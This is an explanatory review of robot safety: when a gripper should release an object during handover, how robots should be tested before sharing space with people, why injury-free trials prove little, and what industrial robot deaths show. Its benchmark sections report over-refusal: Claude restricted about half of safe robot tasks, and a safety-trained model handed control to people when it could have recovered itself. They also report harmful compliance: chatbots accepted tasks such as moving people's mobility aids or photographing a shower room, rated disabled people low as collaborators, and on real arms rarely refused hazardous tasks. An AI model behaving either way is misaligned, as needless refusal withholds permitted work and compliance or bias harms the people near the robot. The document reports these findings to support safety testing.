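Many robots use a single force threshold to decide when to release an object. The robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) let go when somebody pulled with at least 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. If nobody had pulled hard enough after 10 seconds, it opened its gripper anyway. A timer like this is dangerous with anything fragile or hot, because it releases the object when there is the least evidence that anyone is holding it. Intent-Handover uses a vision-language model to choose the object and the grip, but it still relies on a force threshold for the release.

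In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) measured how often such rules fail. Twelve people each received 10 household objects with each of three methods, wearing blindfolds so they could not compensate for the robot's mistakes by watching it. Three experts judged from video whether the person had a firm grip when the robot let go.

One rule opened the gripper when the person's force on the object exceeded 1 newton in any direction. It succeeded in 67.5% of handovers and often dropped the object at the first touch. The other rule waited for the person to lift:

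release if upward force ≥ max(0.8 × weight, 0.5 newtons)

Handovers succeeded 65% of the time. In the failures, the gripper opened too early or stayed closed. It opens when the upward force on the object reaches a threshold. For a 20-gram toothbrush, which weighs 0.2 newtons, the threshold is 0.5 newtons, so a finger that bumps it from below can open the gripper. For a 1-kilogram pan, which weighs 9.8 newtons, the person has to lift with 7.8 newtons. If she grips the pan firmly and waits for the robot to let go, the gripper stays closed. "I have grabbed the object but the robot is still holding it," one participant wrote. Lowering the threshold makes this less common but causes more accidental releases.

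### Testing the grip before letting go

Li and colleagues' own method moves the object slightly and measures how the hand resists. An open palm under a cup resists when the robot pushes down but not when it lifts. A hand that is holding the cup resists both ways. If u is the speed at which the robot tries to move the object up or down, the method models the person's force f as

f = w₁u when the robot moves up, and f = w₂u when it moves down

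The numbers w₁ and w₂ describe how firmly the hand resists in each direction. The software updates its estimate of them 200 times a second, then picks the small movement that should most reduce its uncertainty. It opens the gripper only when it is 99% confident that the hand could carry half the object's weight and push with half a newton both up and down.

This method succeeded in 117 of 120 handovers (97.5%). Some participants found it overcautious, and its average usability score was slightly lower than that of the 1-newton rule (63.5 against 67.9 out of 100), even though that rule failed in about a third of handovers. A developer who tuned the robot only to usability scores might therefore choose the rule that drops more objects. The method works only with rigid objects, and a strong push from the side can still cause an error.

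Touch sensors in the robot's fingers can also help it time the release. In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026) use a VLA to decide when a humanoid robot should let go of a box it holds in both hands. The model receives camera images, the robot's posture, and a summary of the last 0.9 seconds of force on its fingertips. It learned from handovers in which 8 people took the box from a remotely controlled robot. They also tapped the box, shook it and pulled it the wrong way, so that the model would learn when to hold on.

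The force history matters because a brief tug can be as strong as a real attempt to take the box. In one trial, a participant gave two short pulls that peaked at 3.8 newtons, and the robot held on. It released the box when she pulled just as hard for about a second and a half. If the robot had been set to release at 3 newtons, it would have let go at the first tug. On 10 difficult recordings, a model that received only the current force crossed the threshold for opening the robot's hands 51 times, compared with 3 times for the model with the history.

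The robot's arms also yielded when somebody pulled. At the researchers' settings, a steady pull of 2 newtons on each hand would bring the box about 4 centimetres closer to the person. A fast controller beneath the VLA produces this motion, so the person feels the robot give way before the VLA responds.

Ten new participants tested three versions of the system. In half of the trials, the correct response was to release the box, and in the other half it was to hold on through 30 seconds of taps, tugs and wrong-way pulls. The full system responded correctly in 93% of trials, compared with 82% for the version without yielding arms and 54% for the version without touch. Without yielding arms, people sometimes pulled the box away before the robot's hands had opened, causing drops in 4% of trials. Without touch, the robot kept hold of the box in only 1 out of 10 trials in which people just held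 it, perhaps because it mistook the yielding of its own arms for a pull. A VLA with a camera but no sense of touch should not decide when to let go of anything that could hurt someone.

Even the full system let go too soon in 6 of the 50 trials when it should have held on. At least two of these errors were understandable because the participant pulled the way someone taking the box would. But people pull at things before they are ready to carry them, and that error rate would be far too high for a pan of soup. The study also used only a box that takes two hands to hold, so the results may not apply to a cup.

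The system was also slow, with a median delay of 1.7 seconds between the start of the pull and the release, more than three times as long as a whole handover between people. Part of the delay comes from the training, in which the operator waited about a second before releasing, and part probably comes from the design, because the model plans 0.8 seconds of movement before it takes in new readings. The model could not correct a premature release in time, because a dropped object falls 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A reflex to close the fingers again would need its own fast controller.

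In the GENESIS-Handover study, 76% of participants were unsure when the robot would let go, since it had no explicit strategy for release and gave no sign. A short sound or a light as the fingers start to open might make the wait easier.

After that the robot again has to choose when and where to move, this time to withdraw its arm. Ortenzi and colleagues count the handover as finished when the giver lets go, and researchers have studied the withdrawal less than the earlier stages. The obvious danger is that the arm pulls back while a gripper finger is still inside the handle of a mug. The robot should therefore check that its fingers are fully open and that the force on its wrist has gone before it moves, and then withdraw slowly along a path that avoids the person's arm.

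### Knives, hot drinks and people who cannot reach

For safety, a robot handing someone a knife should hold the blade and offer the handle. Ortenzi and colleagues add that pointing a blade at someone can also suggest hostile intent. This rule appears many times in the text used to train language models, but they can still misinterpret a request. "Give me the knife by its handle" could describe the robot's grip or the person's. Chen and colleagues' software takes it to mean the person's. If the robot held the handle instead, the person would have to take the blade, so a robot should follow a fixed rule for sharp objects, whatever the request seems to say.

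With a hot drink, the robot also has to leave the handle free, keep the cup upright and avoid jolting it, and these constraints can conflict. Li and colleagues' method would be a poor choice because it checks the person's grip by moving the object up and down, with targets up to 2 centimetres away. Arms that yield to every pull could also tilt a full cup. Staying upright should be a hard constraint in the motion planner, and the language model or a person should only mark which objects need it. If the model has to recognise that a cup is full, the safe default is to treat every cup as full.

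For both knives and hot drinks, the robot can often avoid the problem by putting the object on the table. Ortenzi and colleagues call this an indirect handover and note that it lets the receiver choose when and how to grasp the object. The robot then doesn't have to judge when to let go into someone's hand. The person has to reach for the table, but for most people a slightly longer reach is better than spilling hot coffee.

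That solution works least well for people who may have the greatest need for a robot's help. Someone with weak arms, or a mechanic lying under a car, may be unable to reach a table. Ortenzi and colleagues describe planners that choose the meeting point according to a person's height, strength and range of movement. Intent-Handover's formula accounts for the length of the person's arms but assumes that they can hold an elbow bent at a right angle. GENESIS-Handover prompts its image generator only for right hands, so the images would be a poor guide for handing an object to someone who can use only their left.

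Release rules have the same weakness. A person with little strength may never pull with 3 newtons, or lift 80% of a full mug's weight, so the robot would hold on until she gave up or a timer made it drop the mug. With a lower threshold, the robot would let go when her hand trembled against the mug. It makes more sense for the robot to test whether her hand can carry the weight, and to keep hold of the mug if it can't. It could then support the mug while she drinks, or fetch a lighter one.

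A language model could ask the person receiving the object in advance which hand they use, how far they can reach and what they find heavy. An engineer or carer could then set the meeting point and the release test to match. These settings would need trials with the people concerned. The participants in the Intent-Handover study were all between 22 and 35, and none of the user studies described here appears to have recruited people with weak or unsteady hands.

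## Testing the whole robot before people share its space

Suppose a kitchen robot's vision-language model fails to notice a hand in the arm's path once in 100 reaches, and the scanner that should stop the arm misses a hand once in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both miss the same hand about once in 100,000 reaches. But if one in twenty of the model's misses happens in low evening sun that also blinds the scanner, both miss the hand about once in 2,000 reaches, 50 times as often. Separate tests of the model and the scanner could measure each failure rate accurately and still not reveal that the failures happen together.

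A robot's parts can also interfere with each other when none of them has failed. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a softer body may reduce the force of a collision but make the robot's movement harder to control. A robot that carries tea could then bruise people less but scald them more often by spilling. Only a test of the complete robot, with the cup in its gripper, would show whether the softer body was worth adopting.

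### Five stages and when to stop

It makes sense to start with the tests that can't hurt anyone. The team should write down the stopping rules before it sees any results, because a failure is easy to explain away after months of work.

| Stage | What the team measures | What should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Written hazards | Whether the model recognises each hazard and chooses a safe response | A response that could lead to serious harm |
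| Simulation | Collisions, closest distances, and whether the robot deals with each hazard in time | A serious hazard that the robot misses or handles too late |
| Real robot with dummies or force sensors | Peak force and pressure, stopping distance, dropped objects, behaviour when a part fails | A force above the limit, or a stop that takes longer than the calculations assumed |
| Supervised trials with people | Near misses, contact forces, interventions, and whether people can predict the robot | An injury, a force above the limit, or a movement nobody can explain |
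| Limited use | The same things over months, and how closely people still watch the robot | An injury, a rise in near misses, or an untested change to the robot or its surroundings |

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, based on the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention. In this model, each safeguard has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and harm gets through when the gaps line up. In the paper's version, if any test finds a problem, the team treats the whole system as unsafe until they have found and corrected the cause and tested again.

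That rule is very hard to meet for a robot that accepts any request in ordinary language. A team can make it manageable by limiting what the robot does. If the arm can't reach the knife drawer or get knives any other way, the team doesn't need to show that it handles them well.

### Recognising harm

Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of 31 harmful tasks, mixed with ordinary ones such as making coffee. Each chatbot rated whether the tasks were acceptable for a robot under its control. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, accepted 10 of the harmful tasks. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted 8, Google's Gemini accepted 3, and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1.

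The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids out of their reach. The prompt didn't mention permission. A robot can trap someone in a room without touching them by moving the wheelchair they depend on.

The wording of a task also affected whether the chatbots accepted it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A written list of hazards should therefore describe the robot's physical actions, since people who misuse a robot are unlikely to name the crime.

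These results show how the chatbots rated tasks, not what a robot would have done, and each chatbot rated each list only once. Some of the scoring is also debatable. In another version of the test, the chatbots rated only how difficult the tasks were, and Azeem and colleagues counted "feasible" as a failure for any harmful task, even though some harmful tasks, such as taking away someone's walking frame, are feasible.

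The same paper tested whether a description of a person changed a model's answer. GPT-3.5 rated blind, mute and paralysed people low on trust as collaborators, though the prompt gave no information about how well they did the task. A team should repeat its hazard tests with different descriptions of the person, especially if the robot will work with disabled people. Lindahl (2025) reports that the journal version of the study calls for independent safety certification, like that in aviation or medicine.

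Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test similar judgement with more realistic material. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which includes 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging how a proposed action would change the danger was 74%.

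Jindal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. They also asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. The robot in the earlier stopping example takes 0.4 seconds to react and brake, so a 0.75-second error could easily use up all the time it has.

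In another part of the benchmark, the models saw an image and a rule about the robot's body, such as a limit of 10 kilograms per arm, and had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases in the main comparison, most often when the rule concerned the gripper. More time to reason helped, but every general-purpose model still broke the rule in at least 30% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples that worked through each object in turn, and it broke the rules less often than any of the others. The failures seem to come partly from a lack of suitable training. A robot's software can also check a weight limit without relying on the model.

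### Newer models and excessive caution

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored current models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images, all taken from generated videos of robots. The model could go ahead, refuse, ask a question or add safeguards. In the tasks with sequences, it could also recover from a failure or call for a person. To get a task right, it had to choose the correct kind of response, identify any risk, and propose a workable next action.

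Claude Opus 5.5 got 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences completely right. GPT-6 Astra got 55.8% and 57.2%. Claude never agreed to a harmful goal, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.4% of the harmful single-image tasks and 1.3% of the harmful sequences.

Both models were much worse at letting safe tasks go ahead. Claude restricted 49% of the safe single-image tasks and 42% of the safe sequences. This could also become a safety problem, because people who have to override a robot all day will get used to overriding it.

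In sequences where GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised the risk and the need for safeguards, it still handled the risk incorrectly 27% of the time. For Claude the figure was 20%. The scoring was fairly lenient, since a response needed to include only half of the safeguards in the reference answer. A plan for carrying soup could meet that requirement by keeping the bowl level, even if the robot didn't slow down near a child.

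Training for safety can also shift errors from one kind to another, which an overall score doesn't show. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples, and its overall score on the sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%. But it also handed control to a person in 55.6% of the cases where it could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1% before the training.

Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Agentic with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person when it should, according to *gemini robotics er 2 explained*. Hansen and Xu also report large gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 on tests of following safety instructions and responding to nearby people.

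*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't certify a complete system or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A good score on ASIMOV-Agentic therefore doesn't justify an integrator letting the model alone control the release of a hot drink.

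### Dealing with a hazard at the right step

A model can recognise a hazard and still deal with it too late. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests for this in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards. Suppose a robot has to put an apple on a plate and finds the plate dirty when it opens the cabinet. If it wipes the plate after putting the apple down, the plate ends up clean but the apple has already touched the dirt. IS-Bench therefore checks hazards before or after the relevant step, instead of only at the end of the task.

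GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, so it mishandled at least one hazard in more than half of the tasks it completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of safe completion, at 42.5%. The models were much worse at taking precautions before a step than at dealing with hazards after one. GPT-4o dealt with only 16.7% of the hazards that needed attention before a step, compared with 81.5% of those that needed attention afterwards, such as a stove left on. Precautions matter more near people because a robot can't undo injuries such as burns.

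These scores came from a prompt with a general reminder to consider safety. When the prompt also required the models to list the risks first, GPT-4o completed fewer tasks (53.8%) but was no more successful at completing them safely. When the prompt contained the specific safety conditions for each task, its safe completions doubled to 67.5%. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may detect more risks without such prompting. Still, these results are a good reason to give the robot the hazard list from the first stage and to enforce the most serious items in ordinary code.

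Nothing in IS-Bench moves unless the robot moves it, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people could create further dangers. TouchSafeBench includes moving people, but the robot's decisions don't change what happens next. A team's own simulation therefore has to include moving people and respond to the robot's decisions.

### Giving the model a real arm

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test that Robocurve published in September. The researchers repeatedly gave five deliberately hazardous tasks to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, which controlled real two-armed robots. In 300 trials, the models explicitly refused only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

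If each model had an equal share of the trials, GPT-6 Astra refused at most 22 times out of 100, though it had almost never accepted a harmful goal in EmbodiSafety. The two tests used different tasks, and a trial without a refusal isn't necessarily a completed harm, since the arm may fail. The response options may also explain the difference, because EmbodiSafety's list included refusing, which may have prompted the models to consider it. Similarly, the chatbots in Azeem and colleagues' study stopped more of the harmful tasks when they were also prompted to say whether each was acceptable. A team should therefore test the robot with the exact prompts and controls it will have when deployed.

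A successful pilot doesn't establish that a robot is safe around people. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives a 96% success rate for a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz. That rate measures how often the system did its job, and a robot could pack every box correctly and still hit someone.

### Three kinds of evidence about one robot

Pagliarani and colleagues argue that nobody should call a robot trustworthy without evidence of three things for the same people, task and setting: the physical risk stays within bounds, people can anticipate what the robot does, and their expectations match what it can do. The paper's example is a humanoid with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient.

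For physical risk, the team first decides which contacts are acceptable for the patient, for visitors and for staff. It then measures a safety margin, which for force is

ρ = 1 − F / F_max

where F is the force of the contact and F_max is the limit for that person and part of the body. A positive margin is within the limit. With a limit of 150 newtons, a contact of 120 newtons has a margin of 0.2 and one of 165 newtons has a margin of −0.1. If nine contacts have a margin of 0.2 and the tenth has −0.1, the average is a comfortable 0.17, but the robot has exceeded the limit. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore use the lowest margin in each trial, and they also record how long the robot takes to return to safety.

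Before each action, the robot should also predict a lower bound on its margin, which the actual margin should fall below no more than, say, 1% of the time. If the bound isn't positive, the robot chooses another action or a fallback such as putting the cup down. The team checks these predictions against the measured margins. If the actual margin falls below the bound in 15 of 300 trials instead of about 3, the predictions are overconfident, even if the robot never exceeded the force limit.

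To test whether people can anticipate the robot, the team has new participants judge where and when it will offer the cup. The test should include recoveries from failure, because a sudden lunge after the robot loses sight of a hand may matter more than many smooth handovers. To check the patient's expectations, the team asks her how hard she thinks the arm can press or what it will do if she pulls away, and compares her answers with the measurements. The team reports overestimates and underestimates separately, because a patient who underestimates the robot's abilities may refuse its help, while one who overestimates them may put her hand where the robot can't detect it.

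All three need testing together because a change that helps with one can harm another. A friendlier face, for example, may make the patient more comfortable but also lead her to expect a gentler grip. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore advise against combining the results into a single score. Their framework is still a proposal, and they present no trial showing that robots that do well on it injure fewer people. The force margin also covers only blunt contact, so hot drinks, sharp edges and pinched fingers need their own limits.

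### Why trials without injuries prove little

The most obvious evidence of safety is that nobody got hurt, but in a small trial it means very little. If each handover has a probability p of injuring someone, the probability that n independent handovers cause no injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

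GENESIS-Handover made 60 handovers in its user study. For that many handovers, the bound is about 5% per handover. A robot with a 4% chance of injuring someone in each handover would still have about a 9% chance of completing all 60 without an injury.

To show that the injury rate is below 1 in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 independent handovers without an injury. At one a minute for eight hours a day, that would take a single robot 625 days. If one person is injured during testing, the total rises to about 474,000, even if the team doesn't change the robot. A rate of 1 in 100,000 isn't an especially strict target, since 10,000 home robots making 20 handovers a day each would cause two injuries a day at that rate.

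The handovers also have to be independent, and repeated trials with the same people aren't. Someone with quick reactions will probably avoid injury in all her handovers, so the fifth tells the team less than the first. Statisticians often allow for this with

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of trials per person and r is how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 to 1. The formula is only approximate for very rare events, but it shows how large the problem is. For 60 handovers with 12 people, an r of 0.3 leaves the equivalent of 27 independent trials and raises the upper bound to about 10%. If each person's results were always the same, the 60 handovers would count as 12, with a bound of 22%.

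Having the same people repeat the handover more times hardly helps. If the same 12 people did all 300,000 handovers and r was only 0.01, the result would be equivalent to about 1,200 independent trials, and the bound would be 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 100,000. The team needs more people, and they need to resemble the future users, because a test with twelve healthy students can't show that a robot is safe for someone with brittle bones, however many handovers they do.

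A software update makes the problem worse, because the earlier trials tested the old software. If the planner runs on a remote model that its maker updates every few months, the team may never finish its trials before it has to start again.

### Measurements that can replace some of the trials

Counting rare injuries before release is impractical, so a team has to measure things that happen more often or that it can cause on purpose. Contact force is the most direct measure. Suppose 60 impacts against a padded sensor average 100 newtons with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is 150. These readings are much more informative than a record of 60 impacts that left no bruise, because each reading shows how close the robot came to the limit.

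These impacts show only how the robot behaves when it works normally. A dangerous impact may come from a fault, such as a frozen camera image or a gripper that sticks. The team should cause such faults deliberately, with a dummy in the person's place. It can cover a camera, cut the network, delay the model's answer by five seconds or put a reflective pan in front of the scanner. It should also combine faults, because a single cause, such as the evening sun, can affect both the model and the scanner, and tests of single faults would miss this.

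Force limits are also uncertain. Pagliarani and colleagues explain that researchers usually use controlled impacts or slow compression to estimate what people can tolerate. A limit for a healthy adult's forearm may be far too high for a patient who can't move her arm away.

Near misses happen often enough for a team to estimate their rate. If a team records 30 in 3,000 handovers, the measured rate is about 1%, and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%. The team could detect a change that doubled the rate within a few thousand more handovers. It has to define in advance the distance and speed that qualify as a near miss, or the count will depend on who watches the video.

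It is hard to estimate injuries from a count of near misses. A team might assume that one near miss in 1,000 would have injured someone, but it can't check that ratio unless injuries occur. Near misses and injuries may also have different causes. For example, training the robot to keep its arm farther from people's elbows would reduce near misses, but the gripper would be just as likely to drop a pan on someone.

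The best substitute for a very large trial is a limit on speed and force that holds whatever the language model does. Engineers can send the safety controller random and worst-case commands and check that the arm never exceeds the limit. They can use data on the controller's components to estimate how often it will fail, as they do for conventional machines. This evidence remains valid after the model changes, provided the arm, gripper and setting stay the same and the model can't alter the limits.

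The team can restrict what the robot can do to address harms that a speed limit wouldn't prevent, such as moving people's mobility aids, which the chatbots agreed to do. It can require the owner to press a button before the robot moves a wheelchair, or have the robot put soup on the table and never in someone's hands. The team can test such rules thoroughly because they don't depend on the model's judgement.

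### Feeling safe and being safe

Teams often ask trial participants how comfortable they felt and how much they trusted the robot. The answers help teams design a robot that people will accept, but like the usability scores for release rules, they don't measure physical risk. Participants in a short trial are unlikely to encounter a one-in-a-thousand fault, so their ratings probably won't reflect it.

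People can also come to trust robots before they have grounds to. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study of caregivers in which a single brief interaction with a soft gripper significantly increased trust in robots. They also warn that people may trust home robots with expressive faces and plush coverings before seeing what the robots can do. A soft surface may well reduce the force of a collision, but it doesn't show whether the controller is reliable.

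People who give a robot low ratings don't always act cautiously either. In another study they cite, participants followed irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy. A team therefore needs to record what people do, such as how often they watch the gripper, step back or stop the robot, and compare this with how well the robot performs.

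Pagliarani and colleagues borrow three more precise questions about trust from earlier work by Lee and See. The first is whether people's trust matches the robot's actual ability. The second is whether people notice differences in ability, so that they trust a robot that grasps objects 90% of the time more than one that succeeds 60% of the time. The third is whether they limit their trust to the tasks the robot does reliably. For example, someone who has seen a robot pick up cups reliably for a week may assume that it also releases them reliably.

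Over-reliance can raise the injury rate even if the robot stays the same. Suppose a robot releases a cup too early once in 1,000 handovers. A new user keeps her other hand underneath and catches nine out of ten of these cups, so one falls every 10,000 handovers. After months without trouble, she catches only half of them, and one falls every 2,000. A one-afternoon trial would measure only the lower rate.

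Pagliarani and colleagues recommend structured first sessions in which people experience the robot's limits for themselves before using it unsupervised. During limited use, a team could repeat this safely by having the robot occasionally let go too early when handing someone an empty plastic cup. Users would consent beforehand but wouldn't be told when it would happen, and the team would count how many people caught the cup. If fewer catch it after three months than in the first week, the team shouldn't extend the robot's use, however highly people rate it.

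## What failures in workplaces and homes show

Trials before release cannot cover everything people do once they are used to a robot. Accident records contain some of what the trials miss, but most recorded robot injuries involve conventional industrial machines, so they can't measure the risk from text-trained agents. The records do show how coordination between a person and a robot fails, and whether the robot needed to understand the person better or only to detect that somebody was there.

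The machines in the factory cases below repeated programmed movements. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a language model controlled any of them, and most of the accidents happened before robots controlled by language models existed.

### Entering during the third cycle

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old American worker entered a robotic cell to adjust a sensor. The worker then told the operator to restart the equipment, to watch it move and confirm that the problem was gone. The cell's three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the worker entered the area of one robot, and its arm came down and pushed the worker's head onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces this account from record 104653.015 of the Occupational Safety and Health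 Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

Nobody can know what the worker believed, but after two normal cycles they may have thought that the repair had worked, or that the arm would stay up long enough for a closer look. The record doesn't include what the robot's sensors detected or how anyone could get in while it was running.

A language model might well have made the wrong prediction here. The worker had told the operator that the plan was to watch, so a model of human behavior could reasonably have given a low probability to the worker stepping under the arm. A better model might have allowed for people leaning in to check a repair. But a scanner that stopped the arm whenever someone was beneath it would not have required a prediction.

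### Restarting with someone inside

Regina Elsea, 20, died in June 2016 at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Alabama. The assembly line had stopped, and she and three co-workers went into a robotic cell to clear a sensor fault. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) quotes OSHA's statement that the robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her. She presumably expected the robot to stay stopped. The accounts don't explain what signal restarted it.

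After investigating the death of a worker at Ajin USA, a car parts supplier, OSHA announced 23 violations and said the company had no procedures to keep machinery from starting up during maintenance. According to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023), Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 in a criminal case over her death, and the court ordered it to pay US$1.5 million in fines and restitution. The usual precaution is *lockout*, in which each worker cuts the power before going in and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can turn the machine back on. Lockout would have protected her even if the robot had no information about her.

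A door sensor alone does not protect a worker inside a robot's enclosure, as an accident on 2 December 2024 showed. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes how an 18-year-old entered an enclosure to work on a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. While he was cleaning, a co-worker who didn't know he was still inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. The system evidently did not check that he had left before it allowed the restart.

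This time the co-worker clearly had a false belief that the enclosure was empty. A robot that tracked people's beliefs could in principle have detected the mistake and warned the co-worker. But it would have needed information that the man was inside, and a controller with that information should refuse to restart. Theory of mind would then mainly help the robot explain the refusal, so that the co-worker would look inside instead of trying to override it.

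In all three accidents, people went in because of a sensor. Michigan State University describes the same thing happening in Michigan, where a worker was cleaning and handling sensors while the robot was still in automatic mode. Workers could open the faulty access gate without first removing a key from the control panel, the step that should have switched the robot to manual. In another of the university's accounts, co-workers knew that a transfer robot had trouble when its sensors didn't detect a part on a rack. The robot activated while a man was kneeling at that rack. He hadn't put his own lock on the gate key, and the robot was in automatic mode when his co-workers found him.

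Text-trained robots will create the same situation. If a kitchen robot has soup on its camera, somebody has to come within reach to wipe it off, just when the robot is least able to see them. The robot should put itself into a safe state before it asks for help. An arm can do this by cutting its power, but a humanoid has to sit down first so that it doesn't fall.

### Hazards that people overlook

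On 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old operator crossed the safety rail around a robot to clear scrap metal from the floor, avoiding a gate that would have stopped the robot. The robot took castings out of a machine, cooled them in a tank and put them into a press. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* lists 27 steps in this cycle, which took about a minute. The robot's back end crushed him. He had apparently thought that end was safe, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026). He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

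A better model of the person might have helped him, because a robot that inferred he was watching its gripper and had forgotten about its other end could have sounded a warning. Legible movement probably wouldn't have helped, since the methods described earlier show where the robot's hand is going but not where the rest of it will swing. A fence he couldn't easily cross, or a sensor covering the floor behind the robot, would still have been more reliable than any inference about what he was thinking.

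In another Michigan accident, according to Michigan State University, a woman had apparently stepped over a lowered safety door and was working on a robot when a second robot came in from the next cell. It struck her head and pinned her between the part it was carrying and a metal fixture. She may have assumed that the neighbouring robots would stay in their own cells. Nobody had locked them out, and the state regulator issued a serious citation for this. The second robot doesn't seem to have malfunctioned. It brought the part to the fixture, as programmed, and had no information that she was there.

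The robot's load was part of the hazard in that accident, as was the probe on the jig in the 2018 accident. Such hazards matter for collaborative arms, which rely on gentle contact for safety. Injuries from these arms are hard to find in public records. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents under the keyword "Robot" between January 2019 and February 2024, and none of the titles mentions a collaborative arm. Accidents with conventional arms are therefore the closest evidence, although those arms are much stronger.

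As with the dinner fork mentioned earlier, a sharp point can make even a low force dangerous. A collaborative arm pressing with 150 newtons exerts 250 times as much pressure through a probe tip of 4 square millimetres as through a pad of 10 square centimetres. A vision-language model could help by recognising the probe, which requires knowledge of objects rather than of the person's mind. Covering the probe or keeping people away from it is more dependable.

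The best-known accident with a mobile robot, also the oldest, happened at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. The automated inventory system had a problem, so Robert Williams was sent to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack. Posch writes that the one-ton vehicles that normally fetched the parts were still active, and that the arm of one crushed Williams from behind. Half an hour passed before anyone found him.

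Williams presumably thought he had taken over a job that the machine was still doing. This is a failure to establish *what* each partner is doing, which a language model could help prevent. A planner that received the instruction given to Williams could have inferred that he would be in the racks and kept the vehicles out. Switching the vehicles off before he climbed up would also have kept them away from him, without any inference.

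People also need to know how to stop the robot. In 1981, a robotic arm crushed Kenji Urada at a Japanese factory after he climbed over its safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the arm's power, but his colleagues didn't know that. A robot at home will meet guests and children who know even less about its controls. It could respond to anyone who shouts "stop", but it would also need an obvious button, because speech recognition can fail in a noisy room.

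### Humanoids near spectators

Some humanoid robots now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report from 4 July 2026. Their makers told the newspaper they weren't aware of any humanoid seriously hurting or killing anyone. Michele Silva, a safety engineer, warned that a robot that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

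The Journal also described two filmed malfunctions, which לוי (2026) covers in more detail in *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*, a Hebrew account of the same report. During a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, a humanoid kicked a child, who according to official reports was not seriously hurt. At a Haidilao restaurant in California, a robot began moving uncontrollably and hit a table, sending dishes and food flying towards the diners. According to the same account, the ISO standard for robots that balance is expected to take effect only around 2028.

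There have been several other incidents:

- In July 2025, Knutsson (2025), in *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears*, described a video of a Unitree H1 flailing violently during a test.
- In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus fell over while handing out bottles of water in Miami, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reported.
- OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) covers a humanoid that collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them, and an XPeng robot that fell on stage in Shenzhen.
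- In April 2026, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, reported that a robot performing at a university in Xi'an had pulled a student into an unexpected hug. Staff had to pull it away.
- In August 2026, robots preparing for events in Beijing crashed into barriers, thrashed about and in one case broke at the waist, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026).

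The Chengdu injury came before the makers' statement to the Journal. Both can be true if the injury was minor or the makers hadn't heard of it, but the OECD's summary doesn't include how badly the person was hurt.

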